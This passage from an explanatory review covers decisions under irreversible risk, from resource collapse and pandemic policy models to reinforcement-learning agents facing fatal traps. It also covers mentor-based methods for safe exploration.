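Diekert objects that most models with a recurring hazard make collapse inevitable even if everyone stops using the resource. Diekert reports that Lemoine and Traeger argue that tipping isn't really random, and that a random hazard stands in for ignorance about what triggers it. But a model with a random hazard leaves out the main benefit of that ignorance, which is that surviving can remove it.

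Researchers still use both approaches. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), regions inside and outside a climate coalition choose their emissions, and above a certain temperature they face a hazard that depends on the temperature. Stabilising the temperature above that level would still leave them at risk, whereas it would make them safe if the tipping point were fixed and took effect immediately.

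### Delayed collapse

An ice sheet may begin an irreversible melt long before anyone can detect it. Liski and Salanié therefore separate the moment when use of a resource triggers a collapse from the moment when the collapse occurs, and assume the user observes only the collapse. They call the probability that a collapse has already been triggered but has not yet occurred the "legacy of the past".

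Suppose a user of the simple model goes from 0 to 1/2, and any collapse follows after a random delay averaging ten periods, with the same chance of occurring in each. After t uneventful periods, the legacy is

e^(−t/10) / (1 + e^(−t/10)).

It starts at 50% and falls to 27% after 10 periods, 12% after 20 and 5% after 30. How the user reached 1/2 now also matters. If use rose steadily over 50 periods, the legacy on arrival is only 17%, because any collapse triggered by the early increases would probably have occurred by then.

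Delay makes expansion more attractive because the user keeps earning until the collapse. With a discount rate of 1% per period, the best step from zero rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

A high legacy can call for either more use or less. If cutting back would do little to reduce the damage, Liski and Salanié find that a user who thinks a collapse is probably coming should take more while the resource lasts. In their simulation of a pandemic, where the collapse is a breakdown of the health system, a planner who prioritizes the economy lets infections rise from 32 to 50 if the planner is sure that no breakdown is on its way, and to as many as 110 if a breakdown is certain.

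A high legacy calls for caution if cutting back would greatly reduce the damage. In a second simulation, the planner puts more weight on preventing deaths and starts with infections at 230. The best policy is a complete lockdown, which lasts longer if the legacy is higher. As time passes without a breakdown, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and gradually lets infections return to 230.

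Experimentation can therefore stop and later resume. This is compatible with Diekert's argument that the one-step result survives a delay, because the two models treat collapse differently. Diekert's users get nothing after a collapse, however much they were taking when it came, so they have no reason to cut back while they wait. Liski and Salanié's planner has a reason to cut back when fewer infections would make the breakdown less deadly.

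Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had a more lenient Covid policy than Finland and Norway, despite similar values and health systems. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus could not be contained, while its neighbours seemed to think they could still prevent a catastrophe. This explanation works only if all three countries thought reducing infections would do little to limit the damage. Otherwise, Sweden's belief would have justified a stricter lockdown.

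Tankov (2025) also finds that the best policy can change direction. In this model, the remaining carbon budget is uncertain, and measurements give only noisy evidence of whether the climate has tipped. People are reluctant to cut emissions before tipping but want to avoid the physical risks afterward. Climate policy alternates between strong and weak as the perceived likelihood of having crossed the threshold changes.

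### Several users

When users share a resource, each keeps the whole immediate gain from taking more but bears only part of the loss from a collapse. In Diekert's example, each user's utility is the square root of their consumption, and the collapse point is again uniform between 0 and 1. The table applies his formulas to users who know that a total of 0.3 is safe, and assumes that they reach the cautious equilibrium, in which they expand once and nobody can gain by deviating alone.

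| Number of users | New total use, γ = 0.8 | Chance of collapse, γ = 0.8 | New total use, γ = 0.99 | Chance of collapse, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 13% | 0.34 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 46% | 0.35 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 88% | 0.36 | 8% |

The best total for the group is the same as for a single user, but ten impatient users together take far more than that. Diekert calls a discount factor of 0.8 unreasonably low and says he chose it to magnify the effect. With a more realistic 0.99, sharing the resource adds only about three percentage points to the risk of collapse.

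If the resource survives the expansion, staying at the new level is best for the group, and no user can gain by taking more. Users who already know that a high enough level is safe can therefore cooperate without outside enforcement, because the threat of collapse deters each of them from exceeding it.

This cooperation depends on trust. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone takes as much as possible, since a user who expects the others to destroy the resource has no reason to hold back. Diekert calculates that with ten users and a discount factor of 0.8, caution is the better choice over a wide range of safe levels, even for a user who thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will take as much as possible. Real people may be less cautious, since participants in a laboratory experiment by Bochet and colleagues on a related game failed to coordinate on the cautious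 equilibrium. Diekert notes that it is unclear whether they could talk to one another, which has made a crucial difference in similar experiments.

Competition can also make users expand too quickly. In a version where users can still consume what remains after a collapse, a single owner expands in several steps to limit how far it overshoots the collapse point. Two competing users take one larger step unless they are extremely patient, because each ignores the damage that overshooting does to the other.

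### Learning without risking collapse

Users can sometimes learn about higher levels without trying them. *Optimal Resource Extraction under Distribution Learning and Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Hamilton--Jacobi Equations* (2026) models a producer who doesn't know the total size of a reserve. The producer learns by extracting and from outside information, such as geological surveys, exploratory drilling and reports about nearby reserves.

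In the simple model, a survey that revealed the collapse point would let the user take the largest safe amount. For a user starting from zero, this would double expected income from 0.25 to 0.5 per period and remove the 50% chance of collapse. For a user already safe at 0.6, who should never expand by trial and error, the survey would raise expected income from 0.6 to 0.8.

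## A learner in a world with hidden traps

A learner may face several actions, one of them fatal, with no reason to suspect any one more than the others. By contrast, people who share a resource with an unknown collapse point at least know that taking less is safe.

Suppose a learner must press one of two buttons in the first round. In world L, the left button leads to a state that pays 1 in every later round, and the right button leads to an absorbing failure state. In world R, the buttons are swapped. The learner sees the same thing in both worlds before pressing.

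Any policy presses the left button with the same probability, x, in both worlds, so the learner survives with probability x in world L and 1 − x in world R. Flipping a coin gives the learner a 1/2 chance of surviving in either world. As with the first pull in the survival bandit, no policy can do better in both.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) states the result in terms of regret. A learner who knew which world it was in would earn 1 in every round after the first, so over a long horizon of T rounds, any uninformed policy loses at least about T/2 in one of the worlds. Later data can't reduce this loss, because the learner is in the starting state only once. The first press reveals which world it is in, but by then it has already failed or chosen correctly.

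*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a version in which the learner chooses between the same two buttons every round. One button gives a reward of 1 and the other is always fatal. A learner that survives its first press has found the safe button and should never press the other one. Many learning algorithms would still press it, because they occasionally try a random action. A learner that presses the fatal button in 1% of rounds lasts another 100 rounds on average. Kosoy calls a state a trap if it forces a loss proportional to the horizon, and points out that algorithms with random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

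### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error in an MDP, rule traps out by assumption. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, set out the usual versions. An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Its diameter is

D = max over pairs of states s ≠ s′ of [ min over policies of the expected number of rounds from s to s′ ].

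A communicating MDP with finitely many states has a finite diameter. An absorbing failure state makes the diameter infinite, because no policy leads out of that state.

The diameter measures how much reward a learner can lose through a mistake. Suppose that after pressing the wrong button, a learner has a 1/D chance in each round of moving to the good state. If play lasts much longer than D rounds, the learner loses about D rounds of reward after a wrong press, or half that on average if it chooses the button by coin flip. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected loss from the coin flip is about 50 if D is 100, about 3,200 if D is 10,000, and 5,000 if the learner can never leave the bad state.

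Regret bounds depend on D for the same reason. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reports that UCRL2, the best-known algorithm of this kind, has regret of order DS√(AT) in an MDP with S states and A actions, and reduces the order to at most S√(DAT). Constants and logarithms aside, the original bound is smaller than T only if T exceeds D²S²A. With three states, two actions and a diameter of 100, this takes more than 180,000 rounds. With an infinite diameter, the bound never becomes informative. Recent theory still assumes a finite diameter. In *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), the constant that governs long-run regret has an upper limit proportional to D³.

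It is often enough to meet a weaker condition, that the MDP is weakly communicating. The learner may then leave some states for good, provided that it would eventually leave them under every policy and that it can travel freely among the rest. Leaving these states does no harm because every policy leads to the same remaining set. The two-button problem violates the condition because the good state and the failure state are both permanent, and the learner's choice determines which one it enters.

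Wang and Si prove that learning is possible again under weak communication, even when the learner knows only a set of possible worlds. A policy whose average regret vanishes in each of these worlds also achieves the best possible long-run average reward in the worst of them. Because exploring can lose a lot of reward along the way, they also design a policy that starts by acting as if the worst world were the true one. It tests this assumption against the data as they arrive and switches to ordinary learning if the assumption fails. Its total shortfall against the worst-case average stays below a fixed bound. In the two-button example, however, the learner gets its first data only after making the only decision that matters.

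Not knowing whether a state can be reached reduces a learner's reward even when no action is fatal. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the best average reward is 1 if a parameter is positive, however small, and 1/2 if it is zero. The smaller the parameter, the longer the learner needs to reach the better reward. No algorithm can determine quickly enough whether a state is unreachable or just takes very long to reach to keep its regret logarithmic in every case.

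Other guarantees allow traps but don't count the lasting damage. Some assume the learner returns to the starting state after each episode, so a fatal error affects only one episode. Others compare the learner only with the best policy from its current state. Under that standard, a learner in the failure state has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there.

### Curiosity and destruction

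Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the second standard can be ruinous, even though it seems very easy to meet because it does not count past mistakes. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones that change over time and never return to an earlier state. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, the value of its policy approaches, with probability 1, the best value available from its current position. Values are discounted averages of rewards between 0 and 1.

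The theorem also requires that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever, an assumption called No Heaven. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' term, "incapacitated".

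The proof first shows that an agent must keep trying everything to be asymptotically optimal in every environment. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, but the agent never repeats some plan there after carrying it out n times. A second environment could be identical until the agent carries out the plan once more, and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same in both. In the second, it keeps earning less than the value of 1 it could get from the plan, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.

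If destruction remains reachable, some plan leads to it with probability at least ε from a situation that keeps recurring. The agent survives n separate attempts at that plan with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. Exploring less and less often only delays destruction, because the agent still attempts the plan infinitely many times.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs an agent, called Inq, that meets the standard when discounting limits how far ahead it looks. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that are optimal only on average over time, but it covers only opportunities for destruction that recur at a positive long-run rate.

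In the theorem, "incapacitated" also covers an agent that was never able to destroy itself, such as a chess program, even though it has lost nothing. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every opportunity to destroy itself only by losing most of its other abilities. The proof doesn't depend on this claim about the real world.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every agent that considers all computable environments. The agent in the proof must do well in every one, including those where a dangerous plan succeeds only on the thousandth attempt. An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior can treat such environments as too unlikely to be worth the risk. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although he couldn't rule out that he was missing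 something wonderful.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that rightly stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that this round never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries action 1 in round 100 and gets 0, its probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103. The expected value of trying again is then at most 0.455, so the agent should settle for action 0. It isn't asymptotically optimal because it may miss the higher reward.

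### What could help with the two buttons

A learner can beat even odds only if it has something missing from the impossibility argument. The table gives the results for the two buttons.

| What the learner has | Average reward in world L | Average reward in world R | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (coin flip) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% in either world |
| A prior that gives world L a probability of 95% | 1 | 0 | 0 in L, 100% in R |
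| A warning label known to be right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% in either world |
| A third button known to be safe, which pays 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A mentor who is right 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% in either world |

A prior in favour of world L guarantees a good result only on average over the learner's own beliefs. If the prior is well informed, the learner fails in 5% of such cases, but it fails every time the true world is R. Knowing which signs indicate danger is more useful. A label helps in both worlds because the learner sees something different in each before it acts.

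*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) names two requirements of the Bayesian approach. The prior must include the true world or something close to it, and the learner must be able to update its beliefs with a feasible amount of computation. If the prior covers only a short list of possible worlds, updating is easy, but it is doubtful that the list includes anything close to the true world.

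The learner also needs a source for its prior. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to childhood, in which parents try to keep the surroundings safe enough that a child may break an arm but not a neck, so the child can learn what danger looks like before facing it alone. For the buttons, this would mean practising on harmless ones with the same labels. The method fails if the labels mean something else in the real world.

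### Starting from something safe

The third button removes the risk but doesn't help the learner find the good state. If the learner presses left with probability x, right with probability y and the safe button for ever otherwise, its average rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so it can't guarantee more than 0.5 in both. Choosing left or right by coin flip earns the same average as the safe button but destroys half of the learners. A learner with a prior should gamble only if it thinks one of the other buttons is more than 50% likely to be the good one, or more than 90% likely if the safe button pays 0.9.

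To expand from a safe starting point, a learner needs a warning signal and a limit on how quickly danger can grow, and two unlabelled buttons provide neither. Suppose a machine overheats at 100 degrees, and each step on a dial raises its temperature by at most 10 degrees. If the temperature is 60 at the current setting, the next three steps are certainly safe, and measuring again after each one may show that further steps are safe too.

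Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow only actions the learner can probably undo. This rule would forbid both buttons, because the good state is as permanent as the failure state. A learner that follows it would therefore miss any benefit that can't be undone.

Some algorithms can satisfy safety limits that are unknown at first. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe two whose guarantees assume that the learner knows a policy well within the limits, observes the safety costs and starts afresh at regular intervals. The margin between the known policy and the limits leaves room for experiments. If the known policy fails on 1% of trips and the limit is 5%, the learner can use an untested policy on 4% of trips, even if that policy always fails. This works only if the learner gets another trip after a failure, because a learner with a single life would be accepting up to a 4% chance of death to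 try something new.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor can show the learner which action is safe, so the learner doesn't have to try the other one. If the mentor answers every question, the learner can copy each answer. The difficulty is asking less and less often without becoming less safe.

Plaut and colleagues model a learner that can ask a mentor for help. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving every round. The learner sees only the mentor's answers, not the payoffs or any near misses. They prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help approaches zero, then in the worst case its chance of survival also approaches zero, even if the mentor never fails.

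To see why, suppose the possible situations are divided into 10,000 sections, and a separate coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose also that the wrong action has an average hazard of 1 in 40,000 per round. Over a million rounds, a learner that asks 1,000 questions gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Its total hazard is about 11, so its probability of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000.

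The learner can do better if the mentor's policy follows a simple enough pattern, such as a driver braking whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance that the learner doesn't know. Specifically, the policy must belong to a known family with a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations aren't too concentrated on hard cases. Both dimensions measure how hard a family of rules is to learn.

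The second assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. If μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and π(x) is the mentor's action there, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The learner doesn't need to know L.

The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor gave the same answer. If it finds one, it usually acts on its prediction. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random occasionally to improve its predictions. The simple pattern in the mentor's choices keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each.

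Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give a more general proof with new bounds in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). If n numbers describe each situation, both the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help and its extra risk of catastrophe over the mentor's shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows this factor without constants or logarithms, so it indicates only how quickly the bounds improve.

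| Numbers that describe a situation | Factor after a million rounds | Factor after a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

For n = 1 and a million rounds, the corresponding factors in the 2024 bounds are 10% for questions and 1% for extra risk, so the learner in the newer version asks fewer questions but has a weaker safety bound. In either version, if situations vary in many ways, the learner needs an enormous number of rounds to become self-sufficient because it has to ask about so many cases.

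The earlier paper left open whether such a learner can earn a high reward as well as survive. In the 2025 work, Plaut and colleagues also prove that the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, even with infinitely many states and no way to undo mistakes. The algorithm never observes rewards or payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The proof uses the fact that the algorithm's guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including failure to reach the good states that the mentor would reach.

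With the two buttons, the algorithm asks the mentor in the first round because nothing is familiar yet. It then presses whatever the mentor would press. If the mentor is right 95% of the time, the algorithm is too, so its regret compared with the mentor is zero.

Kosoy's learner can do better than its advisor in the long run. It starts with a finite list of possible worlds and takes an action itself only if that action is safe in every world it still considers possible. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. With the two buttons, neither press is safe in both worlds, so the learner delegates. The advisor's choice reveals the world, so one delegation is enough. In general, with a discount factor of γ, the average regret shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) while the number of delegations grows like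 (1 − γ)^(−1/4). At γ = 0.9999, these factors are 0.1 and 10, but the constants that multiply them grow quickly with the number of possible worlds.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, works in any computable environment. The more it expects to learn from watching its mentor, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it earned more reward than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

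Mentee's guarantee doesn't rule out falling into a trap. In the long run, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's from wherever Mentee is, so a trapped Mentee satisfies the guarantee because the mentor couldn't escape either. Its rule also doesn't require it to hand over control in the first round, so it might press one of the two buttons on its own and fail. Cohen and colleagues say that the agent explores safely but could still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs.

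All these methods depend on the mentor, and the one in the 2025 paper also depends on measuring similarity accurately. A learner that mistakes a new danger for a familiar situation won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. They would also like learners to become cautious without a mentor, as a person might after a serious but not fatal case of food poisoning. This requires some mistakes to be harmful but not fatal, and the two-button example has none.
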